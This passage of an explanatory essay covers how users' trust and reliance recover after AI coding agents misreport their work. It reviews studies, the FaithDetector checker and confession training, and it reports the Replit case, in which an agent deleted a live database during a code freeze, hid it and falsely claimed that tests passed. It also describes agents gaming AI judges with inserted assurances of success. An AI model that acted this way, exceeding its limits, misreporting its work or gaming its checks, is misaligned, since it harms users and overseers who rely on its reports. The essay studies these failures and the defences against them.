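Denials work only when there is some doubt about what happened. Esterwood and Robert observe that the study in which denials worked described the violation in audio, while the study in which they failed showed it on video. They suggest that the audio made it easier for listeners to imagine another cause. The two studies also differed in other ways, but the comparison implies that when an agent has misreported its work, a denial is likely to persuade a user who only suspects this and to fail with one who has opened the log.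 This is troubling because the denial then works best on the users least able to tell whether it is true.

Denial can also make things worse. *WSM-Aware HRI* mentions research in which denial did worse than no repair, and the accountant in the hiring study who denied a proven mistake seemed as dishonest as a cheat. An agent should therefore deny a fault only when it can point to something the user can inspect. Running the tests now would not show that the agent ran them earlier, but many testing tools leave traces, such as a cache or a timestamped report file. An agent that says "the run wrote this file at 14:05" gives the developer a way to check its claim. If it has no such trace, it would do better to say that its account and the log disagree.

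### What a promise is worth

An agent that promises to run the tests next time is partly making a claim about its abilities, namely that it can run them and can make its later actions match what it says now. Like the commitments in an apology, the promise is empty if nothing carries over to the next session. Otherwise, it is only as reliable as the saved instruction or software it depends on.

Even within one session, a promise that doesn't change the agent's behaviour is likely to fail before long. The user in the earlier calculation revised the estimated chance of a false report from 5% to 9.5% after one discovery. On the same assumptions, the chance that the next ten reports are all true is (19 × 20) ÷ (29 × 30), or about 44%, so an agent that promised accurate reports would more likely than not break its promise within ten tasks. According to Nesset and colleagues' result, it would then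 lose more trust than if it had only apologised. The loss may be deserved, since the user would have learned that the agent still misreports its work and that its promises don't predict what it does.

How soon a user notices a broken promise depends on its wording. "I'll be more careful" is too vague for the user to tell when the agent has broken it. If the agent instead promises, "I'll paste the test output under every report," the user can see at a glance that a report without the output breaks the promise, whether or not the tests passed. The model could invent the output, but the user can compare it with the log or rerun a single test.

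A company's promise can be more reliable than its agent's, because the company can change the software and stands to lose customers. The promise is credible to the extent that the company names the fault, identifies the version that contains the fix and publishes how often the agent misreported its tests before and after. Customers can then hold the company to that claim, even if the agent that apologised to them has no memory of it.

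## Changed conduct and reports that can be checked

Behavioural repair works through conduct or evidence instead of words. For example, an agent that promises to paste the test output under every report can also start doing it. What the user gains depends on the form of repair.

| Form | In the case of the unrun tests | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the statement | The agent withdraws "all tests pass" everywhere it wrote it. | A true account of this job |
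| Finishing the work | The agent runs the tests and repairs what fails. | Working code |
| Preventing repetition | The developers make the software block any report on tests that have not run. | Fewer false reports about tests |
| Supplying evidence | The software attaches the recorded test output to every report. | Less need to take the agent's word |

Correcting a false statement can take more than a reply to the user. In a case that Yang and colleagues followed to its end, an agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten, and also saved the wrong total in a project file. The next developer or agent would have read that total, so the original agent had to correct the file through a pull request. This fixed the record but gave the user no new reason to believe the agent's next count.

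### When a machine corrects itself

It may matter who makes the correction. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly bot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the conversation, Drew corrected the claim for a third of the participants. Another third got the correction from a web page, and the rest from a second chatbot, "Dr. Kerry", which the researchers introduced as an expert. Participants then rated Drew on seven-point scales.

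| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

The three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally well, but Drew seemed more trustworthy and more expert when it corrected itself. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction left Drew's credibility undamaged. Their data can't show this, because they measured credibility only after the correction and had no group in which Drew made no mistake. Drew may have lost credibility in all three groups, but less when it corrected itself.

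Drew raised its error before anyone had complained, though the error was about spinach rather than about Drew itself. Coding agents seldom seem to do this. When a developer finds in the log that no test ran, the correction comes from outside, and Drew fared worse when corrected that way. To get the benefit of self-correction, an agent probably has to report the error before the user looks.

Several participants trusted Drew after it corrected itself because they took the correction as a sign of honesty. One thought it showed that "he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but Drew had learned nothing, since the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. The correction gave people accurate information about spinach, but it also gave this participant an unfounded belief about Drew's future accuracy. When Drew didn't correct itself, some people reinterpreted its small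 talk. One took the error about nutrition as dishonesty and decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

People who had told Drew more about themselves also changed their minds more, but only when Drew made the correction. Sen and Lee therefore advise designers to treat small talk as groundwork for later repairs. But small talk would presumably also make people more likely to accept a friendly chatbot's mistaken corrections.

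Fixing a mistake may add less to trust than one would expect. In the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, a robot arm sometimes misplaced a piece or failed to grip it. The arm then either named its error and corrected it, or made a vague admission and left any fixing to the person. Trust did not reliably differ between the two responses. Neither response helped when the arm had only frozen for 15 seconds, perhaps because it had already started moving again. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest benefit from the fix. Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite work by Lane and others in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored trust better than robots that waited for permission or did nothing.

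The same experiment tested whether a consistent fault damages trust less than a changing one. Eighteen participants saw the arm fail in the same way three times, and 36 saw three different failures. Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 to 5.69 after the first failure. After that, whether the failures were the same or different made no reliable difference to trust. After the second failure, people who saw different failures thought the robot was less intelligent than the other group did, but this difference had gone by the third.

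A consistent fault should still be easier to work around than an unpredictable one, as Lee and See found with older automation. A developer who knows that an agent always misreports one kind of test can rerun only those tests. Tabatabaei and colleagues asked people how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed, but those ratings would not show whether people had learned when to watch it.

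### An update that nobody could inspect

Sen and Lee write that demonstrating an improvement persuades people more than promising one. They cite an experiment in which trust rose above its starting level after a "model update" (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, 2024). However, the participants mostly saw an announcement of the update rather than a demonstration of improvement.

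The 300 participants judged whether a simulated AI had correctly identified pictures, either of shapes or of animals. Half the pictures showed familiar things, such as a rectangle or a cat, so people could spot the AI's errors. The others showed invented shapes or obscure animals. The AI was right about eight of the first ten pictures, two of the next ten and eight of the last ten. Before the last ten, the AI apologised, denied fault, promised to do better, or announced that its model had been updated, after which participants waited six seconds. A comparison group received no message.

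After the run of errors, trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 on a seven-point scale in the shape task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task. Better performance alone restored part of the lost trust. One participant who had received no message wrote, "The AI has to re-earn my trust." Among participants who received the update announcement, trust ended higher than it had begun and about 0.7 points above the comparison group in both tasks. An apology was the next most effective message, a promise did little better than silence, and denial did worst. Pareek and colleagues report that participants doubted whether an AI could make promises at all.

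The AI improved by the same amount in every group, so the extra trust came from the announcement, which may have helped people make sense of an improvement they could see. But the AI was only as accurate at the end as at the beginning, and its accuracy had dropped in between, so participants had no good evidence for trusting it more than they had at first. Similarly, a notice that a coding agent's model has changed is a reason for the user to test the agent again, because until then the notice only makes the agent look more reliable.

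Pareek and colleagues also found that people were more willing to accept an AI's answer about an unfamiliar picture, which they could not check, if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. The odds of acceptance were about 1.6 times as high. A developer might similarly accept an agent's account of its testing because its description of the edits was accurate. That inference is reliable only if errors in the two kinds of claim tend to occur together.

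### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database and gave false accounts of its work. The customer, Jason Lemkin, runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, and was posting daily about an app he was building with the agent.

The agent had apologised before the deletion. On the seventh day, according to Gizmodo, it admitted to being "lazy and deceptive" and apologised for doing what Lemkin had explicitly told it not to do. Lemkin also had it write an apology letter, which it sent to Replit's team. In a post that Athrappully quotes in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (2025), Lemkin complained that the letter "hid the worst facts". Tom's Hardware likewise places the letter before the deletion.

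Within about two days, the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the program. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The apologies had added text to the conversation, but the agent could still run the same commands. The case involves one agent on one project, and the later offence was worse than the earlier ones. It shows that an agent can apologise and reoffend, but not how often agents do.

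Lemkin learned of the damage because a batch job stopped working and he pressed the agent to explain why. By his account, the agent had hidden the deletion and claimed that its unit tests passed, which closely resembles the false work report in the earlier example. He also accused it of fabricating reports and user data (SFist, 2025).

"I destroyed months of work in seconds," the agent confessed, according to Fortune (2025), although Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. It also told him that he could not get the data back, because a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) was impossible and it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin posted soon afterwards, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work" (quoted in LatestLY). If he had believed everything in the confession, he might have given up on data he could recover.

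Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim about the rollback without its help. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which states that a rollback includes database changes. Lemkin called the agent's statement a lie, but SaaStr's later account suggests a simpler cause, that the agent had no access to that documentation. If so, the rollback claim was a competence failure, whatever explains the claim about the tests.

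Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. The company also announced several changes to the product.

| Change | What it does | Does it make the agent's word more reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases for development and live use | Keeps the agent away from live data while it builds | No |
| Easier restoring of earlier versions | Lets users recover data whatever the agent tells them | No, but they depend on its word less |
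| Access to Replit's documentation | Gives the agent correct information about recovery | Probably, for claims about recovery |
| Planning-only mode | Lets users discuss changes without the agent making any | No |

The separate databases are the strongest repair, because they would have prevented the deletion no matter how many warnings the agent ignored. But none of the changes would stop the agent from falsely claiming that tests had passed. SaaStr noted at the time that the planning mode would not truly enforce a code freeze, and wrote only that the agent would "presumably" describe recovery correctly in future.

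There is little reason to think that any of these measures repaired Lemkin's trust. After the deletion he posted that he would never trust Replit again, but by July 22 he was using it again. According to Athrappully, he said he went back because he knew Replit and other platforms would not be much better. He was relying on it again within days because it was convenient, but his view of the agent's statements had changed. He told Fortune that if he had known better, he would have challenged its claim about the database and found out that it was wrong.

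Lemkin also changed his work so that less depended on the agent. SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production* explains that the company kept its main content on an older publishing system because it could not trust the agent with that content. In late 2025, after Lemkin had given a talk at Replit, SaaStr (2025) nevertheless described the agent as part of the team. A person can reasonably hold both views, as long as the agent has no access to anything that person can't do without.

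### Reports that carry their evidence

For false reports, the equivalent of a separate database is a report that the user can check without asking the agent. Yang and colleagues propose that each claim of success should include the version of the work it concerns, the conditions under which the agent tested that version, the supporting record, and what remains unchecked.

The paper illustrates the difference by rewriting the report on the plugin that an agent had tested only against a stand-in for the main program, OpenCode. An accurate version would have given the result of that limited test and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." The agent would still get credit for the work it did, and the user would know what to try next.

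Sometimes putting the record next to the claim is enough to let readers check it. The report "All clean" was based on one line of output, which showed that the code checker had examined 236 files and applied no fixes. Anyone who saw that line beside the claim could have noticed that it didn't show whether there were any errors.

A link to evidence can also mislead. One agent told a user that a fix was "already on that PR", meaning the pull request they had been discussing. The fix existed, and a link to it would have worked, but the pull request had been merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. The health check behind the report "deployed and healthy" was also real, but it was for an older version. Users therefore need to check both that the evidence exists and that it concerns the right thing. If they don't follow a link, it only makes the report look more reliable.

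The evidence is also stronger if the software records the output as the tests run and attaches it without the model's involvement. The user can then check the summary against an independent record. This makes a false claim about the tests much easier to catch, though it doesn't make the model more honest.

Yang and colleagues suggest that when one agent hands work to another, its progress notes should separate established results, with their evidence, from checks still to be done. Otherwise the next agent may treat "all tests pass" as settled and build on it. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether reports in this form help people make better decisions.

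### Automated checking

Few users will compare every claim with the log, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do it for them. It uses the model GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the record of the work up to that point. It returns a verdict on each claim, with the evidence and reasons. The checks follow the kinds of error in the team's catalogue of false reports.

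They compared it with the plain request to find any unfaithful claims, made to the same model with the same records. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports that people had already checked. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Unfaithful claims missed | Faithful claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
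| Simple request | 289 | 195 | 78 |

Yang and colleagues summarise the results with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. For unfaithful claims, F1 combines precision, the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful, with recall, the share of unfaithful claims that the method flags. FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, and the simple request reached 80.42%. On unfaithful claims alone, the scores were 88.91% and 67.92%. The gap in macro-F1 is smaller because both methods did well on faithful claims, which were far more common.

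In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the false claim, but the simple request did not. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because no later step confirmed that the file existed, even though the command normally creates it.

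When FaithDetector doesn't flag a claim, that is good evidence that the claim is faithful. About 20.5% of all claims in the test were unfaithful, but only 3.3% of unflagged claims were. That is below the 8.3% at which a five-minute check was worthwhile in the earlier example. A clean result for a whole report is weaker evidence, because reports in this test contained nearly six claims each. If errors were independent, a report with six unflagged claims would still have about an 18% chance of containing an unfaithful one. Missed errors probably cluster in difficult reports, which would lower that figure.

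The researchers warn that their labels may share errors with FaithDetector, and that they have not tested it on companies' private code. FaithDetector also depends on accurate records. If a broken tool returned last week's results as if they were new, a report based on them could be out of date and still match the log.

FaithDetector helps users check an agent's report when they run it themselves. It could also run before the report is delivered, so that the agent can correct false claims first. Users would then see fewer false claims, but the remaining ones would be those the detector missed, in reports that looked thoroughly checked. Yang and colleagues therefore want it to support human review rather than replace it.

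### Training agents to report honestly

All of these measures leave the agent as inclined to overstate its success as before. Changing that inclination probably requires changing what training rewards.

In December 2025, OpenAI described a training method that uses what it calls confessions. After the model answers, it is asked to report separately whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admissions in it don't reduce the reward for the answer. The aim is to make telling the truth the easiest option for the model. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and found that it often confessed to misconduct that its answer had concealed. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

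In the case of the unrun tests, such a model might still write "all tests pass" in its summary and then confess that it had run none. The method therefore makes a second report more honest, which helps only if the user or another checker reads it. Greenblatt got much the same result by asking his agents whether they had completed the full instructions. A model can also confess only what it can tell about its own work. An agent that mistook an old results file for a new one could repeat the mistake in an honest confession.

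Yang and colleagues propose rewarding ordinary work reports directly, by scoring the work and the report separately. To test this, they would keep the work the same and vary only the report. Suppose an agent adds an explanatory label in six places but reports seven. In an accurate report, it would list the six and state that the seventh is missing. In an overcautious one, it would withdraw the whole claim. All three versions should get equal credit for the work, but only the accurate report should get full marks for reporting. Without the overcautious version in the comparison, a model could score well by reporting as little as possible, and its users would have to inspect everything themselves.

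An automated checker like FaithDetector could supply the reporting score at low cost, but a model trained against it might learn to write the kinds of false claims the checker misses. Yang and colleagues point to Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to simulate software responses learned to insert assurances of success. These raised its scores from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate. In another system, SALMON, an assistant began adding notes that its answers were helpful or perfect, until its developers introduced a rule against judging its own performance. A coding agent that learned to exploit its checker like this would score better on honesty while its users had more trouble catching its false reports. Developers would therefore need to compare some of its reports with the logs, using a method that was not part of its training.

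## Return to old habits

A developer who once caught an agent reporting tests it never ran may be accepting its test reports unchecked again a month later. This may be reasonable, for example if the software now attaches the recorded output to every report and the developer has compared enough reports with the log to be satisfied. But the agent may not have changed, and the developer may have just stopped checking.

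### Three developers who no longer check

Users return to old habits when their reliance on the agent rises back to its earlier level without evidence that the agent has become more reliable. This is easy to confuse with two other patterns of reliance.

| | Before the discovery | A week after | A month after | Evidence since the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned recovery | Accepts reports | Reruns the tests | Accepts reports | The agent has improved, and the developer's checks confirm it |
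| Return to old habits | Accepts reports | Reruns the tests | Accepts reports | None that the agent has improved |
| Reliance that never fell | Accepts reports | Accepts reports | Accepts reports | None that the agent has improved |

All three developers accept reports before the discovery and a month after it, so a researcher who measured reliance only at those two times would find no difference between the developers. Measuring it in the week after the discovery would identify the developer who never changed. To tell earned recovery from a return to old habits, the researcher would also need to know what the developer checked during that month and whether the agent had improved.

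These labels don't show whether the developer was wrong. Where errors are easy to fix, someone who never started checking may have been right. Some cases also fall between the categories. By the earlier calculation, a developer with a long record of checked reports could reasonably stop checking after four clean checks, even if nobody had changed the agent. Those checks are some evidence that the agent's false report was rare, though they don't show that it has improved. A developer who stops because the company has announced a new model has no such evidence.

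### Why checking fades

Checking always takes time but only occasionally saves it. By the earlier calculation, a five-minute check was just worth making, on average, once a discovery had raised the estimated risk to 9.5%. But users don't get that average benefit from each check. At that rate, about nine checks in ten find nothing, and the other saves an hour. A user who receives ten reports a day would spend 50 minutes checking them for an average net gain of about seven minutes.

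If the user skips the checks, the days that follow will probably be uneventful, which is much weaker evidence of the agent's reliability than it can seem. Suppose one agent misreports 5% of the time and another 20%, and a third of false reports come to light without a check. The 5% agent is about 31 times as likely as the 20% agent to have twenty checked reports all prove true, but less than three times as likely to have twenty unchecked reports with no false one coming to light. On average, four of the 20% agent's twenty reports would be false, and there is a one-in-four chance that none would come to light without a check.

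Users who stop checking an agent also lose their main way of finding a reason to start again. They still face the deadline that led them to delegate the work, and because the agent works unattended, they can take on other jobs that compete for their attention.

Researchers who study older automation call insufficient checking of a machine "complacency". *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews these studies and finds that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Both experts and beginners showed it, and simple practice did not overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, which leads people using imperfect decision aids to make omission errors, where they miss a problem because the aid did not point it out, and commission errors, where they act on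 wrong advice. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

A company that responds to a false report by telling its developers to check everything should therefore not expect the instruction to help much. The people in these studies mostly supervised equipment or used decision aids, which is different from checking a written report that all tests pass. But having several jobs compete for attention is close to normal for someone who runs coding agents.

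Experiencing a failure may reduce complacency more than hearing that one could happen, though only about the function that failed. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the system missing faults, while the others only heard that it might fail. The first group was later less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors, but was no less complacent about the system's diagnoses and made as many commission errors.

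The experiment had 24 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect on how they treated the diagnoses. But the result suggests that doubt can spread too little, the opposite of blanket distrust. Participants had learned that the system could stay silent when something was wrong, but they had never seen it make a wrong statement. Similarly, a developer who has caught an agent inventing a test run may keep rerunning tests for a long time but never think to check its report that a fix is live.

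### Advice that is always wrong

People may not lower their reliance even on an AI system that is wrong every time, unless someone tells them it is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

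The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did. The table gives the share who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

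| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Adviser right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third (420 students), conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Third, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| Third, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
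| Fourth (263 adults), AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Fourth, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The adviser's record made a large difference when participants saw the correct answers, but no reliable difference when they did not. The gap between 48% and 38% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that a consistently wrong adviser is more persuasive than a good one.

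The 67% who followed the adviser after it had been right four times gave up a correct answer to do so. The fifth question in that experiment was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the adviser was always wrong. Participants who had seen it fail four times mostly resisted. Feedback thus protected people from a bad adviser but left them exposed to a single error by a good one. An agent whose work reports have been true for months is in a similar position when it writes its first false one.

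In the first experiment, many people followed an adviser they knew to be bad. They rated the adviser that had been wrong four times at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% took its advice on the fifth question. Over the first four questions, where participants were very sure of their answers, the share who sided with it when they disagreed had fallen from 56% to 35%. The jump back to 61% looks like a return to old habits within a few minutes. Jones and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that the fifth question was one the participant felt least sure about. If so, developers could start relying on an agent again whenever it moves into code they don't know well, even if their opinion of it hasn't changed.

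Participants also seem to have rejected many false claims without holding them against the adviser. In the third experiment, people who never saw the correct answers sided with the adviser in 81% of early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. By the fifth question, however, those who had talked to the adviser that was always wrong were no warier than the rest. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need outside confirmation before they conclude that an adviser is unreliable. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, it would help explain why a developer who merely finds a report odd, and fixes the problem, might treat the next report as usual.

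The fourth experiment compared an AI adviser with other participants in the same role. On the first question, before the AI had any track record, it won 83% of disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers. Reliance on the AI therefore started high, and it fell when people learned of mistakes. If people start out relying heavily on any fluent AI system, they may also drift back to that level over time, but these experiments were too short to show whether they do.

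Jones and colleagues gave participants feedback after every conversation or after none, so they did not test what happens when a user catches one false report and cannot check the next. Their results suggest that once feedback stops, little will correct the user's reliance, whether it is too high or too low. In the second experiment, where participants got no feedback, the adviser's persuasiveness did not change systematically from one conversation to the next. The experiments do not show whether reliance would gradually increase after a single exposed error.

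Other differences limit how far the results generalize. The advisers made false claims about physics and probability, never about their own work. Participants had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing extra for being right. A developer whose release depends on the tests has more reason to be careful, but also more competing demands.

### Early and late errors

The timing of an error also affects how trust and reliance recover. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people assessed 14 legal cases, each before and after receiving advice from an algorithm. Trust fell after both early and late errors and then recovered quickly, whereas it recovered only partly in the drone experiment described earlier. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

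Kahr and colleagues think that people who have seen a system perform well become more tolerant of an occasional error. That tolerance is reasonable if they could tell that the system performed well, but people can become just as tolerant after fifty reports that nobody checked. Someone who discovers a false report after relying on an agent for a long time without checking its work may then dismiss it as an exception, even though they don't know whether the earlier reports were true.

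A second experiment seems at first to contradict this. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine screening images for military threats or for content harmful to children. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. The AI made no mistakes for some participants and wrongly flagged one harmless image for the others, at the beginning, the end or a random point. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

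Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came at the end, compared with 3.35 when the late error was minor. In the military setting, people who saw a serious late error gave ratings about 0.85 points lower than those who saw no error. There were no significant differences in the social media setting.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because Freel and colleagues measured trust only once, after the last image. Some participants had just seen the classifier fail, while others had seen it fail on the first image and then classify 13 correctly. The lower ratings from the first group may therefore show only that their trust had not had time to recover. One participant who saw an early error wrote that the classifier went from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Another, who saw the same sequence, said that the later successes didn't "mean anything",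 because the classifier could still make substantial mistakes.

Both participants were partly right. The classifier was equally accurate regardless of when the error occurred, so trust that depends on the error's timing is partly misplaced. Freel and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by arranging for a session to end well. But participants could look at each image and judge the later classifications for themselves, so those who regained trust had some evidence for it. Developers who receive a series of later work reports have no such evidence unless they check some of them. Freel and colleagues measured trust but not reliance, meaning whether people acted on the classifications.

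### Following advice that seems wrong

People may also keep relying on an AI system whose advice they already doubt. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people, none of them security professionals, to set up a work laptop with help from a chatbot. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three of five tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a version trained to give bad advice, such as using a password of three or four characters, turning off the automatic screen lock or running two antivirus programs.

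Participants followed the chatbot's wrong advice in 16 of the 30 sabotaged tasks. Some suspected nothing. One of them called running several antivirus programs a "smart move", presumably because several defences sound better than one. But four participants followed the advice even though they rated their trust very low. One of these four reported "little confidence" in the instructions for configuring the firewall but followed them, having no experience with firewalls.

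Trust could also rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. One person gave the chatbot the lowest possible rating after it recommended disabling the screen lock. On the next task, they raised the rating to three out of five and made a password from a person's name and a pet's name, much as the chatbot suggested. Another person refused to disable the screen lock but trusted the chatbot slightly more after that task than after the previous one. Lit and colleagues concluded from the chat log that this person's trust rose because the chatbot had given accurate directions to the settings menu.

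More generally, they found that people confused accurate directions with trustworthy advice. Users can easily check directions, because the button is either there or not, but they may never see the harm from opening a firewall port. A coding agent gives users many similar small confirmations when it names files that exist and quotes lines that are in the program. After a developer discovers that the agent said something false, these confirmations could restore the developer's confidence in its test reports, even though they provide no evidence about its testing.

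The experiment doesn't directly test what happens after a discovery. Nobody told the participants about the bad advice until the end, so they had suspicions at most. They had no internet access, and the instructions told them to complete each task based on the chatbot's advice, so it is less surprising that they went along with it. Many of them never reduced their reliance in the first place. The experiment does show that doubt alone may change little when someone has a task to finish and no other source of advice.

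### What developer surveys can show

*Building Trust Recovery Flows* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, reports that only 29% of developers trust AI tools, 11 points fewer than the year before, while adoption has climbed to 84%. This might look like a return to old habits on a large scale. The post doesn't name the survey behind these figures, but the 84% matches the 2025 Stack Overflow survey mentioned earlier, so they may come from it and be more than a year old. They are more useful as an example of how to read such surveys than as a current estimate.

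If trust in AI tools falls while their use rises, that does not show that anyone has gone back to old habits. In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 70 use AI tools and 40 trust them. A year later, 84 use them and 29 trust them. The 14 new users might work for companies that have just adopted the tools, and might never have trusted them. The 11 who lost trust might be long-standing users who caught false reports and now rerun every test. In that case nobody has returned to old habits, but the totals would be the same if all 11 had checked for a week and then stopped.

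Survey questions about trust and use alone cannot separate these possibilities, because a developer who accepts every report and one who checks them all both count as users. Jason Lemkin would have counted as a Replit user both before the agent deleted his database and within days afterward, although he had become much less willing to believe what the agent told him. To detect a return to old habits, researchers would have to ask the same people repeatedly how much they check an agent's reports and whether they have caught a false one since the last survey.

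The 11-point fall in trust might also be an improvement. If developers used to trust AI tools too much and have since noticed their errors, their trust could now be closer to how reliable the tools are. Trust could equally have fallen because developers started giving the tools harder work, on which the tools fail more often.

### Following users for longer

No published study appears to follow the same users for weeks after they discover that an AI agent has misdescribed itself. Long studies are scarce in this field. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions measures trust and reliance within a single session, immediately after the intervention, so it cannot show whether the effects last.

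The closest experiment is in Kahr's December 2025 dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*. Participants planned deliveries with AI help in four sessions over two weeks, while the AI's performance changed. Across the dissertation's five studies, Kahr found that trust and reliance changed differently over time, and that people did not always adapt well when performance changed. Some early experiences anchored their behaviour, so they relied on the AI too much or too little for a while. As people grew familiar with a system, they tolerated its errors more, which Kahr notes "may not always be appropriate". This tolerance is at least compatible with a return to old habits. However, the AI's errors were in its performance, and participants did not catch it making false statements about its own work.

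*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports on interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. They could clearly point out its flaws but had come to trust it anyway. They may have trusted it because they knew where it failed and could work around it, as operators of older machines did with constant faults, or they may have trusted it out of habit. Interviews after the fact can't easily distinguish the two, because people who have grown used to a system will naturally attribute their trust to experience.

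The same experts said that inconsistencies and frequent attempts to improve the system had disrupted their trust, because they lost some control and understanding of it. This complicates the idea of earned recovery, since an update that fixes an agent's false reports may also change other things users had learned to expect. They would then have to work out again which of its reports to check.

Reliance can also fall over time. *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI* discusses a study that surveyed more than 1,000 people in the United States six times over ten months. They became less willing to delegate tasks to AI, especially personally meaningful ones, while delegation of professional writing stayed fairly steady. The article reports these results second-hand and does not link the decline to the discovery of any error. Still, the difference between personal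 and professional tasks is consistent with work pressure sustaining reliance, since people can easily go back to writing a personal letter themselves but still have the same work reports to finish by the same deadlines.
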